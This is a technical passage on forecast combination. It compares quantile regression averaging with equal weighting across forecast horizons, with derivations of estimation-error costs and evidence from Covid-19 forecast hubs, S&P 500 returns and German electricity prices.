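The forecasts can also converge. Suppose today's price is 20 euros above its long-run mean, and two autoregressive models multiply that gap by 0.9 and 0.85 for each day ahead. Their forecasts are 18.0 and 17.0 euros above the mean for tomorrow, 9.6 and 6.4 for a week ahead, and 1.0 and 0.2 for four weeks ahead. The difference between them grows from 1.0 to 3.2 euros, then shrinks to 0.8. Once every forecast is close to the same mean, all sets of weights with the same sum give nearly the same quantile, so choosing among them gains little.

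Forecasts from models with different long-run means do not converge in this way. After a shift like the one in German prices, a model fitted to the years before 2021 and one fitted to the years since could give different forecasts at every horizon, so the right weights could still improve accuracy a year ahead.

Stock returns are a real example of predictability fading as the horizon lengthens. Chen, Galvao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-smoothing Uniform Inference for Quantile Regression*, related monthly returns on the S&P 500 index from 1926 to 2024 to the market's earlier volatility. Their regression had volatility as its only input and did not combine forecasts. High volatility lowered the bottom quantiles of the next month's return and raised the top ones. At horizons of 3, 12 and 24 months, the effect shrank and the estimates became less precise.

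### The cost of estimating the weights

When the potential gain from fitting the weights is small, fitting them helps only if estimation error reduces accuracy by less than that gain. This reduction can be estimated from the shape of the pinball loss and the sampling error of the coefficients.

Suppose a fitted quantile is d euros away from the true one, and f is the probability density of the price at the true quantile, in probability per euro. The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(q) − τ. This is zero at the true quantile and about f × d at a distance of d, so the extra loss over the whole distance is about

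½ × f × d².

To find the typical size of d, suppose first that the company estimates only a constant, from n independent days. The share of prices below the true quantile varies around τ with a variance of τ(1 − τ)/n. Moving the quantile by one euro changes this share by f, so the variance of d is τ(1 − τ)/(n × f²). Each further coefficient adds the same amount, averaged over days like those in the training window. With k coefficients, the average extra loss is therefore

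½ × f × k × τ(1 − τ)/(n × f²) = k × τ(1 − τ)/(2 × n × f).

If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then f = φ(z)/σ, where z is the standard normal quantile at level τ and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The loss at the true quantile is σ × φ(z). Dividing the extra loss by this gives the relative excess loss:

k × τ(1 − τ) / (2 × n × φ(z)²).

The sampling variance in this derivation is a special case of the covariance formula that Chen and colleagues give for quantile regression. The last expression is calculated from that theory, not measured in an experiment. It assumes that days are independent, the equation has the right form, errors have the same normal distribution every day, there are many observations for each coefficient, and new days resemble the training window.

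For the company, with six coefficients and 180 independent days, the excess is about 2.6% at the median and 7.4% at τ = 0.95. If σ is 10 euros, the fitted 0.95 quantile is typically wrong by 3.9 euros, which adds about 0.08 to a loss of 1.03. The mean plus a constant has only one coefficient, so its excess is 0.4% at the median and 1.2% at τ = 0.95. At τ = 0.99 the formula gives 23% for QRA, but this is unreliable because fewer than two of the 180 prices should exceed the quantile.

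The formula doesn't include the horizon or the size of the errors, so with the same number of independent observations, estimating the weights would reduce accuracy by the same percentage at one month as at one day. But the possible gain from fitting them may be smaller at one month. In the example with two forecasts, QRA has two more coefficients than the mean plus a constant. When the shared error is 5 euros, the gain easily exceeds the accuracy lost by estimating them from 180 independent days. When the shared error is 20 euros, QRA needs about 120 independent days to match the mean plus a constant at the median and about 340 at τ = 0.95.

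### A dispute about estimation error

Researchers who combine point forecasts have long known that a simple average is hard to beat, a finding called the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis attributed it in 2009 to uncertainty in the estimated weights, which can make a simple average more accurate when the ideal weights are nearly equal. Estimation error can outweigh the gain from ideal weights only if that gain is small, so Elliott derived limits on its size in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011). In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues accept estimation error as one cause but add others, including weighting formulas that do not suit the situation.

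*The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that the sampling variability of a combination's accuracy depends only on the estimated parameters of the models in the pool, not on the estimated weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes this as contradicting the earlier explanation.

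The disagreement is largely about sample size, because the 2022 result describes what happens as the sample becomes very large. The expected loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small error in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of that error. This increase shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, whereas the effect of errors in the models' own parameters can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. With 5,000 independent days, the company's excess loss at τ = 0.95 would be under 0.3%, which it could reasonably ignore, but a company that forecasts a month ahead may have the equivalent of only a few dozen independent days.

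*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that the variability from estimating the forecasting models can easily hide the differences due to the weights. A short comparison of QRA and the plain mean may therefore find no significant difference even if one is better.

### Overlapping errors

The formula for the excess loss assumes independent days. This is reasonable for good one-day forecasts but not for overlapping forecasts, whose errors are correlated. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) cites the general result that, for a series with a stable mean and stable correlations, the errors of the best linear h-day forecasts follow a moving average of order at most h − 1. Errors h or more days apart are therefore uncorrelated, while closer ones may be correlated.

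Correlated errors matter most when the inputs also change slowly. If the forecasts were the same all week and the price stayed above the fitted quantile all week, the seven days would give the regression little more information than one. In the covariance formula that Chen and colleagues use, the sum of the covariances between different days accounts for this. If the inputs are independent of later shocks, the formula implies that n overlapping days are worth about

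n / (1 + 2 × (r1 × s1 + r2 × s2 + … + r(h−1) × s(h−1)))

independent ones. Here rj is the correlation between hits and misses j days apart, where a hit means a price at or below the quantile, and sj is the correlation between an input and its own value j days earlier. If the input never changes and rj falls in a straight line from 1 to zero over h days, the denominator is exactly h. At a horizon of seven days, 180 days would then be worth only about 26.

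The loss of information is usually smaller than this limit. In the autoregression with a fraction of 0.9, 180 days are worth 36 to 57 independent days at a seven-day horizon and 21 to 40 at 14 days. The lower figures are for the intercept at the median, and the higher ones are for the weights at τ = 0.95. These calculations assume that the forecasts, and the gaps between them, persist as strongly as the price. The table shows the resulting excess loss for QRA with six coefficients and for the mean plus a constant.

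| Horizon | QRA, median | Mean plus constant, median | QRA, τ = 0.95 | Mean plus constant, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.6% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 7 days | 11% | 2.2% | 24% | 4.6% |
| 14 days | 17% | 3.8% | 36% | 7.6% |

To match the plain mean at τ = 0.95, QRA would need an ideal gain of roughly 19% at seven days, compared with about 6% at one day. The percentages for QRA at 7 and 14 days are rough because there are only a handful of independent observations for each coefficient. But they show how a method that works well for tomorrow's price could be less accurate than a plain mean two weeks ahead, even if the market doesn't change.

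Overlap does much less harm when the inputs vary independently from one day to the next. A simulation in *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) used growth rates measured over 1 to 10 quarters, so neighbouring rates shared up to nine quarters. The inputs were random numbers drawn afresh each quarter, so sj was zero for every input. The method made no adjustment for the overlap, yet its 90% ranges for the coefficients contained the true values 89% to 91% of the time at every horizon.

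The intercept is the exception. Its input is always 1, so overlap should make it less certain. Its ranges also had the right coverage, but probably because of the simulation's design. The simulation ranked the shocks within each country and used the ranks to choose the outcomes' quantiles, so the right share of outcomes fell below each quantile at every horizon. This removed most of the error that overlap would normally cause in an intercept. Price forecasts move slowly from day to day, so the simulation is weak evidence that forecasters can ignore overlap when using QRA.

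The effect of overlap on the weights depends on how the forecasts in a pool differ. If the gaps between them come from fresh randomness in training, as with neural networks refitted every day, the gaps may change sign from one day to the next. Overlap then adds little error to the weights on those gaps. It adds a lot of error if one model's forecasts stay above another's for weeks at a time.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on what is being forecast. De Gooijer (2022), in *Penalized Averaging of Quantile Forecasts from GARCH Models with Many Exogenous Predictors*, combined quantile forecasts of monthly stock returns and found almost the same loss relative to equal weighting at one month as at six. The target was a single month's return, which is a poor guide to the next month's, so the six-month forecasts had largely unrelated errors. Total returns over six months would have overlapped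 far more. De Gooijer's formula for the uncertainty of the weights contains no covariances between different months, so it would understate that uncertainty for a slowly changing price.

Overlap also makes it harder to tell how uncertain the weights are. Chen and colleagues simulated regressions with 200 observations in which the input and the errors each had a correlation of 0.8 from one period to the next. A test that should have rejected the true coefficient 5% of the time rejected it 11.9% of the time at the median and 18.7% at τ = 0.9, even though it included a standard correction for dependence. Their own method reduced the rates to 7.7% and 14.1%. A company that relies on such tests would too often conclude that its weights differ from equal weights.

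### Outcomes that arrive late

The company can't learn from a 30-day forecast until 30 days after making it. Longer horizons therefore have shorter histories if forecasting began on the same date for every horizon, as Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast*, which describes a software package for calibrating intervals at several horizons. After storing forecasts for 60 days, the company has 59 pairs of forecasts and outcomes at a one-day horizon, but only 30 at a 30-day horizon.

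Waiting longer provides more pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but the newest forecast with a known outcome is always h days old. After a change in the market, a 60-day training window takes 60 days to drop all the forecasts made before the change at a one-day horizon, and 89 days at a 30-day horizon. The delay also slows down the feedback rules that adjust an interval after each hit or miss. Wang and Girolimetto write that the bound on these rules' coverage error over a limited period includes a delay term that increases with h.

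Equal weighting can also become outdated, because the constant added to the plain mean comes from past errors, but QRA has more coefficients that can become outdated. The damage is greatest when the models that used to be more accurate become the less accurate ones.

### Models that change places

If the two forecasts whose own errors have standard deviations of 5 and 10 euros swap accuracy, weights fitted before the swap become outdated. Leaving out the shared error, the combined forecast then has an error variance of 20 with the right weights, 31.25 with equal weights and 65 with the outdated weights. Compared with equal weighting, the outdated weights add three times as much variance (33.75) as the right weights remove (11.25), so fitted weights have to be right on three days in four to match the average variance of equal weighting.

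Suppose the models swap rankings every 120 days, and the company works out the new weights perfectly as soon as it sees one outcome from a forecast made after the change. Its weights are then wrong on 1 day in 120 at a one-day horizon and on 30 days in 120 at a 30-day horizon, where the whole gain from fitting them disappears. A real regression would do worse because it needs many outcomes to detect the change. This example is deliberately severe, and the delay does little harm if the ranking of the models is stable.

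Models can also rank differently at different horizons, even when their forecasts are made on the same day. A model that relies on the latest prices may forecast tomorrow's price best but be nearly useless for next month's, for which a model of fuel costs and generating capacity may be better. Ghelasi and Ziel observe that statistical models are mostly used for short horizons, where recent prices make them accurate, and models of supply and demand for long ones.

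They also found that the relationships in a price model change with the horizon. They fitted a standard regression for German prices separately at horizons from 1 to 360 days, before and after the energy crisis. The effects of recent prices, demand and renewable generation fell quickly at first, as expected. At longer horizons some of them returned, with no clear pattern and sometimes with the opposite sign. The coefficients on fuel prices were sometimes negative, although higher fuel prices should raise electricity prices.

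These are the coefficients of a forecasting model, not combination weights, but they still affect QRA. If QRA combined forecasts from such models, the errors of those forecasts would behave differently at each horizon. QRA could also fit the same kind of accidental relationship when its inputs and the price both wander over long periods.

### Fitting for the wrong horizon

A company has more outcomes for its one-day forecasts than for its seven-day ones, so it may fit QRA on the one-day forecasts and use the resulting equations at both horizons. The argument that no other weights can be more accurate than the ideal ones then doesn't apply at seven days, because the coefficients are ideal for the one-day horizon.

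In the autoregression, the equations fitted at one day give an interval that extends 0.72 either side of the forecast. If the company puts the correct seven-day forecast into them, the interval has the right centre, but the seven-day error has a standard deviation of 0.88, so the limits are only 0.82 standard deviations from it. The nominal 90% interval then contains about 59% of prices at seven days and about 54% at 14 days.

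The pinball loss at each limit is 53% higher at seven days than it would be with the correct width. This increase is more than twice the 24% that estimation error adds in the example with overlapping forecasts, and collecting more one-day outcomes would not reduce it. A plain mean of the forecasts, with a range built from its own seven-day errors, would cover about 90% of prices and easily beat QRA.

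The centre of the interval can also be wrong. If the input is today's price instead of a forecast, the one-day equation multiplies today's deviation by 0.9, but the correct multiple for a week ahead is 0.48. Using the one-day equation for next week's price lowers seven-day coverage from 59% to about 54%.

This fault can look like a weakness of QRA at long horizons, because coverage falls steadily as the horizon grows. Refitting the equations on seven-day forecasts and the prices that followed them corrects both the centre and the width of the interval, but leaves fewer independent observations. Wang and Girolimetto's package keeps a separate record of errors for each horizon for the same reason.

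## What comparisons across horizons have found

Most tests of QRA cover only next-day forecasts, so there is little direct evidence on longer horizons. Zaborowski and colleagues forecast up to 12 months ahead, but they used only one forecast at a time, so they had no combining weights to compare with equal weights. The closest comparisons come from two studies of Covid-19 and one of stock returns.

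A clean test would keep the same pool at every horizon, fit the weights separately for each, correct the plain mean using its own past errors, and report scores and coverage at each horizon. None of the three studies does all of this.

### One-week weights in the British epidemic

In March 2020, a group of epidemic modellers advising the British government began collecting short-term forecasts of Covid-19. *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic* (Funk, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the forecasts made between 24 March and 14 July and compared QRA with equal weighting.

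Six institutions supplied 11 models, of which one was purely statistical, one was partly statistical, and nine simulated the spread of infection or the progress of patients through hospital. The four final targets were occupied intensive-care beds, all occupied hospital beds, new patients in hospital, and deaths. Teams forecast each target for every day of the following three weeks, which gave 71,887 predicted days across the nations and regions of the UK.

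The inputs to QRA were the models' own quantiles at the level being forecast. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best past WIS one week ahead. They varied five features of the method:

- the length of the training window, from one to five weeks
- whether the weights had to be non-negative and sum to one
- whether each quantile had its own weights
- whether each English region had its own weights
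- whether the equation had an intercept

With five window lengths, these choices allowed 80 versions of QRA. Equal weighting had only two versions, the mean and the median of the models' quantiles.

Equal weighting had a better WIS than most versions of QRA. The best versions tended to beat it, but Funk and colleagues concluded that QRA "did not noticeably outperform the mean ensemble". They also cautioned that the best versions were found through a wide search.

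Such a search can produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose all 80 versions were exactly as good as equal weighting, and their measured scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3%. If these errors were independent, the best version would look about 7% better than equal weighting. The errors were surely correlated, because the versions shared the same forecasts and outcomes, but even with a correlation of 0.75 the best version would look about 3.6% better.

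The design of the winning version is also a reason for caution. It used only the latest set of past forecasts, with separate weights for every quantile and region, no intercept, and weights that summed to one. For horizons up to a week, a single set of daily forecasts provides at most seven outcomes for each region and target, all on neighbouring days, so estimation error should be severe. The version may have won because it adapted quickly to a changing pool, or by chance, since 80 versions were compared.

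The QRA ensemble's weights fluctuated widely from one forecast date to the next, and every model received weight at some point. Teams revised their models throughout the period, the definitions used in the official data changed several times, and some teams did not submit forecasts every week. Funk and colleagues suggest that these changes altered the models' relative accuracy from week to week. If so, past performance would be a poor guide to the right weights.

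### Coverage at one and two weeks

Coverage depended heavily on the target. QRA and equal weighting were both well calibrated for deaths and new patients at one week, and they remained so at two weeks even though QRA's weights came from one-week forecasts. Both were less well calibrated for occupied beds, particularly in intensive care.

The one-day equations in the earlier autoregression gave intervals that were far too narrow a week ahead because their inputs were point forecasts. The British study used quantiles as inputs, so each model's range could widen for the second week.

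Suppose two models' 90% intervals for hospital beds are 20 and 40 beds wide at one week, and 40 and 80 beds wide at two weeks. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 at both limits, the combined interval is 25 beds wide at one week and 50 at two weeks. The weights may be wrong for the second week, but the combined interval still widens as the models' uncertainty grows, and it will be too narrow only if the models' own intervals are too narrow.

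The British results are therefore evidence about two of the meanings of "worse at longer horizons": poorer coverage and a smaller advantage over equal weighting. They are less informative about the second, because they show that the advantage was small but not that it shrank from the one-week horizon to the two-week horizon.

In one case, relative performance improved with the horizon. Almost all the individual models consistently beat a forecast of no change at two weeks, but at one week the no-change forecast sometimes did better. A model's errors can grow with the horizon while its advantage over a simple benchmark also grows, if the benchmark's errors grow faster.

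The epidemic peaked in early April, then declined steadily for most of the study. The models struggled to predict the timing and height of the peak. Good results during a decline may not carry over to a new wave.

### Trained weights over four weeks

A much longer comparison uses data from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts of weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested equal weighting against weights trained on past accuracy.

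Their main trained method first scores each model by its relative WIS, in which 1 means as accurate as a baseline that projects the latest count forward. Lower is better, and the calculation allows for missing forecasts. The method keeps the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks, and gives each a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS).

If θ is zero, the weights are equal. If θ is 5, two models with relative scores of 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 73% and 27%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the combined forecast the best WIS over the training window.

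The method then takes a weighted mean or a weighted median of the models' quantiles. Suppose three models' 0.9 quantiles for weekly deaths are 100, 120 and 200, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The weighted mean is 135 and the weighted median is 120. If a software error changes the third model's quantile to 2,000, the mean rises to 585 but the median stays at 120.

The Hub's weighted median is not a form of QRA, because it has no intercept, cannot have negative weights and does not come from a regression. It estimates only one parameter, θ, and uses the same weights at every quantile, horizon and location, whereas plain QRA with ten models and 23 quantile levels needs 253 coefficients. Its results therefore show how well weighting models by past accuracy can work when estimation error is small.

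The researchers developed the methods on forecasts made through April 2021. They then fixed the settings and tested the methods on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, in the United States and Europe.

| Forecasts | Better mean WIS for cases | Better mean WIS for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US, July 2020 to April 2021 | Trained | Trained |
| US, May 2021 to March 2022 | Equal weighting | Trained |
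| Europe, May 2021 to March 2022 | Equal weighting | Equal weighting |

The first row is the weakest evidence because the researchers used those forecasts to choose the settings. In the second US period, the trained median beat the equally weighted median for deaths in nearly every week. For cases it did much worse, with a mean WIS about 2,387 higher, while the trained mean's was about 2,005 higher.

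Ray and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the stability of the models. Two models consistently forecast deaths well, and the trained method gave them more weight. Rising cases also give advance warning of deaths, while cases have no comparable leading indicator.

The ranking of the best models for forecasting cases kept changing. In July 2021 a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened to another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Both times, the trained method raised the model's weight just as its accuracy fell.

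To find out how stable the best weights were, the researchers calculated them for each week after seeing the outcomes. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so even knowing last week's best weights exactly would have been of limited use.

Uneven coverage also contributed to the European result. The European hub covered 32 countries and, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, placed no restrictions on who could submit. Roughly half of the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left many countries with only a few forecasts to combine, while equal weighting used every available forecast.

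All these comparisons average the scores over the four horizons. They show that forecasts combined with trained weights can be less accurate than those combined with equal weights when the models' accuracy rankings change, but they do not show that the difference is greater at four weeks than at one.

### Errors before a peak

A separate analysis of turning points does compare horizons. The researchers identified 159 local peaks in weekly cases and 146 in weekly deaths, and examined the forecasts made one week before each. For cases, the trained methods were more accurate than equal weighting in the peak week, but their errors were much larger in the weeks after.

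While a wave is growing, models that extrapolate growth perform well in the training window and so receive more weight. Their forecasts are still accurate for the next week, when cases peak, but much too high for the weeks after, when cases fall. Trained weights therefore improved case forecasts at one week but made them worse at longer horizons. For deaths, training did not make this overshooting worse.

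This comparison favours any method that forecasts low, because a peak can be identified only after it has passed. This bias is an example of the forecaster's dilemma. Trained weights presumably had some advantage in the weeks when growth continued, but the sample excludes those weeks. The overall scores are a fairer measure, and equal weighting also scored better on them for cases in the second US period.

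Capping each model's weight at 20% or 30% of the total greatly improved the trained median's WIS for cases, mostly around peaks. The researchers tried the caps after seeing what had gone wrong, so the size of the improvement is probably overstated.

Results from forecasts of the 2022–23 mpox epidemic in the UK are less clear, because the effect of the horizon depends on the error measure. In *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, the top-ranked and weighted combinations had the lowest mean absolute errors at one and two weeks, and the unweighted combination had the lowest at three and four. By mean squared error, the unweighted combination was best at every horizon. These results concern one country and a method other than QRA.

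### Separate weights for each horizon

Ray and colleagues also tested whether each horizon should have its own weights. They calculated the models' relative scores and θ separately for forecasts one, two, three and four weeks ahead, and compared the results with those from weights shared across all four horizons. For forecasts of cases, separate weights were slightly better at one and two weeks and slightly worse at three and four.

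One likely reason is that outcomes arrive later at long horizons. The table shows the number of usable pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each location, with one forecast date a week.

| Training window | One-week forecasts | Four-week forecasts | All horizons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 5 | 26 |
| 12 weeks | 12 | 9 | 42 |

The pairs in the last column overlap, but sharing weights across horizons still gives the four-week weights more data, including the newest one-week results. The disadvantage of separate weights at long horizons shrank as the training window lengthened, which supports this explanation.

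The researchers' other explanation is that shared weights may improve forecasts at long horizons but worsen them at short ones. WIS values are larger at three and four weeks, so those horizons contribute most to the total that the shared weights minimise. Separate weights correct this at one and two weeks.

This test is the most direct evidence in the three studies that having to estimate weights reduces accuracy more at longer horizons. The effect was small, and the method tested has only one number to estimate per horizon. QRA has many more coefficients, so a short record would probably hurt it more. The test compared two sets of trained weights with each other, so it does not show whether either beat equal weighting at four weeks.

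### A version of QRA in the American tests

During development, Ray and colleagues also tried a weighted mean with non-negative weights that summed to one. They chose the weights by minimising the WIS directly instead of deriving them from each model's score. At its best settings, this method was about as accurate as the best versions of the weighted median. But its accuracy depended more on the length of the training window and the number of models, so it would have been riskier for a forecaster who had to choose those settings in advance.

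One variant gave each quantile level its own weights, chosen to minimise the pinball loss at that level. This is constrained QRA on the matching quantiles, which Wang and colleagues used for electricity demand. Separate weights made the mean WIS worse than sharing one set across all levels. They also narrowed the distributions and worsened tail calibration, more so for cases than for deaths.

The British study found the opposite, since its best version of QRA used separate weights for each quantile. The American result is probably the better guide because it comes from about nine months of forecasts for more than 50 states and territories, with direct comparisons of the two approaches at several window lengths. The British version was the best of a large set in a short test. Neither study reports whether separate quantile weights do more harm at longer horizons.

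### Stock returns at one and six months

The results for stock returns are much more favourable to fitted weights. De Gooijer used data from 1951 to 2016 to forecast quantiles of the S&P 500's monthly risk premium, which is the return on American shares above that on a safe asset.

The method uses 14 economic variables, such as the dividend yield, inflation and the volatility of the premium. For each variable, it forecasts every quantile in two ways. A parametric model uses fixed equations to relate the variable to the expected premium and its variance, while gradient boosting estimates the shape of the relationship from the data. A quantile regression with an adaptive lasso penalty then combines the 28 forecasts. The penalty is heavier for forecasts that had small weights in a first fit, so weak ones drop out. The method is therefore a form of lasso QRA with quantiles as inputs.

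The first fit used 168 months of data, and the window grew one month at a time to 791, giving 624 one-month forecasts. The table shows each method's pinball loss divided by that of equal weighting, so a value below 1 means the fitted method had the lower loss. The first figure in each pair is for one month ahead and the second is for six.

| Method | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
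| Hybrid, both kinds of forecast | 0.772, 0.771 | 0.817, 0.817 | 0.813, 0.806 | 0.746, 0.742 |
| Parametric forecasts only | 0.878, 0.875 | 0.891, 0.885 | 0.856, 0.853 | 0.808, 0.811 |
| Boosted forecasts only | 0.942, 0.946 | 0.967, 0.973 | 0.914, 0.910 | 0.891, 0.892 |
| Penalised linear quantile regression | 0.760, 0.759 | 0.824, 0.821 | 0.818, 0.815 | 0.719, 0.715 |
| Hybrid, simulated data | 0.641, 0.649 | 0.810, 0.823 | 0.802, 0.811 | 0.621, 0.662 |

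On the real data, the hybrid's loss was 18% to 26% lower than equal weighting's, and the advantage was the same at six months as at one month. The advantage was statistically significant at all four levels and both horizons. The combination of boosted forecasts alone was not significantly better than equal weighting at any level or horizon.

The last row comes from a simulation with 300 to 399 observations, in which only two of 28 outside variables affected the outcome. The hybrid's advantage was smaller six steps ahead than one step ahead at all four quantile levels, and it fell most at τ = 0.95, from 38% to 34%. De Gooijer describes the ratios at the two horizons as virtually the same, and with only 50 simulated series, some of the difference could be noise.

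### How much the stock-return results prove

Cutting the loss by a quarter is a very large improvement for a change of weights alone, and far more than the few per cent that Wang and colleagues found for New England demand. This suggests that something was wrong with the equally weighted forecast.

If the errors are normal with a constant standard deviation, better calibration alone could lower the loss at τ = 0.95 by a quarter only if the equally weighted quantile lay at about the 83rd percentile instead of the 95th. De Gooijer does not report coverage, so the loss ratios do not show how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from choosing better predictors.

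The benchmark had two weaknesses that could produce such a gain at any horizon, whether one month or six. It was a plain mean of the quantile forecasts, with no constant to correct past errors, whereas the hybrid had an intercept that could correct a persistent bias. The benchmark also kept every predictor, including irrelevant ones that another method could discard.

The simulation supports this reading. With its coefficients, a departure of volatility from its normal level should shrink to about a third of its size after five steps. If the hybrid's gain came mostly from following volatility, the gain should have fallen much more than it did between one step ahead and six.

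The ratios may also be stable because of how the forecasts were constructed. The paper describes its method in detail for one month ahead but only briefly for six. Its formula for the forecast error uses the predictors' values at the date of the outcome, which a forecaster would not know six months earlier. This may be a notation error, but if the forecasts did use those values, the longer horizon changed only how old the fitted coefficients were, and nearly identical results at the two horizons would be unsurprising.

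The results also do not show that combining forecasts was necessary. Penalised linear quantile regression, which De Gooijer treats as a standard alternative to averaging forecasts, had a lower loss than the hybrid at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 at both horizons.

Even with these reservations, the study is a counterexample to the claim that fitted weights must lose their advantage over equal weighting as the horizon lengthens. It bears only on this kind of degradation, because ratios of losses do not show whether the loss itself grew and do not measure coverage.

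### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in much more than the horizon.

| | UK epidemic | US epidemic | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons | 1 and 2 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks, mostly averaged | 1 and 6 months |
| Record used for the weights | 1 to 5 weeks | 12 weeks, many states | 168 to 791 months |
| Forecasts in the pool | Changed from week to week | Changed as teams joined and left | The same 28 throughout |
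| Restraint on the weights | Non-negative and summing to one, in the best version | One number for all the weights | Adaptive lasso |
| Target of the fit | One-week WIS | WIS over all four horizons | Pinball loss at each quantile |
| Equal weighting | Mean or median of the models | Median of all the models | Mean of all the forecasts, relevant or not |

The length of the record is probably the most important difference. The British weights were never fitted to more than five weeks of data. By the earlier formula for estimation error, 28 unpenalized weights and an intercept would add about 39% to the loss at τ = 0.95 with 168 independent months, and about 8% with 791. The 39% is rough because so few months fall in the tail. These figures suggest that the stock-return method needed its penalty in the early years but could have used a much weaker one by the end.

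Penalties alone cannot explain the disagreement. The Hub's weights were the most constrained of the three, yet they forecast cases less accurately than equal weights did. Constraining the weights makes them less noisy, but it does not help when the best models change from month to month. The stock-return pool had a fixed set of predictors and methods, so its weights had a better chance of reflecting lasting differences in accuracy.

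The two studies also fitted their weights to different horizons. The British QRA used weights fitted to one-week forecasts, which could have put it at a disadvantage in the second week. The Hub's weights were shared across horizons and influenced more by the longest ones. Neither study therefore compares equal weighting with weights fitted and tested at a single long horizon.

A company forecasting electricity prices a week or a month ahead can keep its pool fixed and store years of forecasts, as in the stock-return study. But its forecast errors would be more closely related than those for single monthly returns, and its market can change as abruptly as an epidemic. The favourable result at six months is therefore weak evidence that electricity prices would give the same result.

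## Setting up and monitoring a combiner at longer horizons

A company that wants a range for each of the next seven days must decide how much the seven sets of equations should share. Fitting each horizon separately leaves few independent outcomes for the longest horizons. Using the same equations for all seven makes some intervals too wide and others too narrow.

### Three designs

Let fm,h be model m's forecast for h days ahead. A separate regression for each horizon gives every coefficient its own value at every horizon:

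Qh(τ) = β0,h(τ) + β1,h(τ) × f1,h + … + βM,h(τ) × fM,h.

The company can instead share the weights across horizons and keep only the intercepts separate:

Qh(τ) = β0,h(τ) + β1(τ) × f1,h + … + βM(τ) × fM,h.

Alternatively, the combiner can make each coefficient a smooth function of the lead time, or horizon, h. If that function is linear, the weight on model m is am(τ) + bm(τ) × h, and the intercept has the same form.

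| Design | Coefficients per quantile, 5 models and 7 horizons | The same, 30 horizons | Data behind each weight | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 42 | 180 | One horizon's outcomes | Estimation error at long horizons |
| Shared weights, separate intercepts | 12 | 35 | All horizons' outcomes | Wrong weights if the models' ranking changes with the horizon |
| Straight lines in lead time | 12 | 12 | All horizons' outcomes | Wrong shape, especially at the shortest and longest horizons |

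Estimating the company's five weights from 220 independent days adds about 5% to the loss at τ = 0.95, by the earlier formula for estimation error. Because of overlap, in the autoregression used earlier, the company would need about 700 days of records at a seven-day horizon, and about 1,000 at 14 days, to match 220 independent days. With a shorter record, sharing is safer.

To share weights across horizons, the company stacks the records for all horizons in one regression and adds a column for each horizon, equal to 1 in that horizon's rows and 0 elsewhere. Raising the seven-day intercept then changes only the seven-day losses, so the earlier result about coverage inside the training window holds at each horizon. The straight-line design has only two intercept terms, so its coverage in the training window can be right overall but too high at the middle horizons and too low at both ends.

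Stacking the horizons adds less information than the same number of independent rows would, because one surprise next Friday causes errors in all seven forecasts of Friday's price. Long horizons also dominate the fit because their losses are larger. Dividing each horizon's losses by the average loss of the plain mean at that horizon corrects this.

Shared weights work best when the same models are good at every horizon, which is not always the case. *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) reports that early and late lead times differed enough for specialised models to do better, while neural networks trained on all lead times tended to improve only the middle ones. In the American Covid-19 test, however, separate weights were slightly worse at the longest horizons. A reasonable compromise is to share weights within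 groups of horizons, such as one to two days and three to seven days.

Users can make this choice by accident if they keep the software's defaults. The package described in epiforecasts' *Forecast ensembles using Quantile Regression Average (QRA)* (2024) fits one set of weights with no intercept by default, and fits a separate combination for each horizon only if the user asks for it. The default can suit models that supply quantiles, whose ranges already widen with the horizon, but a pool of point forecasts needs the intercepts.

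### Smoothing weights over the lead time

A single straight line may be too rigid for weights that change quickly over the first day or two. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) blended three weather models at hourly lead times of up to 240 hours. The best weights varied greatly from hour to hour, partly because the models' biases followed a daily cycle and partly because of noise. Trotta and colleagues therefore replaced each model's hourly weights with straight segments joined every 24 hours, which takes 11 values per model. If the weights sum to one at each joint, they also do so in between.

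The blend of all three models was significantly better than a blend of two, but the study did not compare smoothed weights with equal ones. It fitted weights on each half of the data and tested them on the other half, so some weights relied on data from after the test period, which a working forecaster would not have had.

Berrisch and Ziel (2023) directly compared separate, shared and smoothed weights in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*. They combined quantile forecasts from eight neural networks for the 24 hourly German prices of the next day, and tested the results on 554 days. Their method updates non-negative weights as prices arrive instead of refitting a regression, so it is not QRA. "Forgetting" means giving older results less influence.

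| Weights | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.2950 |
| Shared by all hours and quantiles | 1.2933 |
| Separate for each hour and quantile | 1.2936 |
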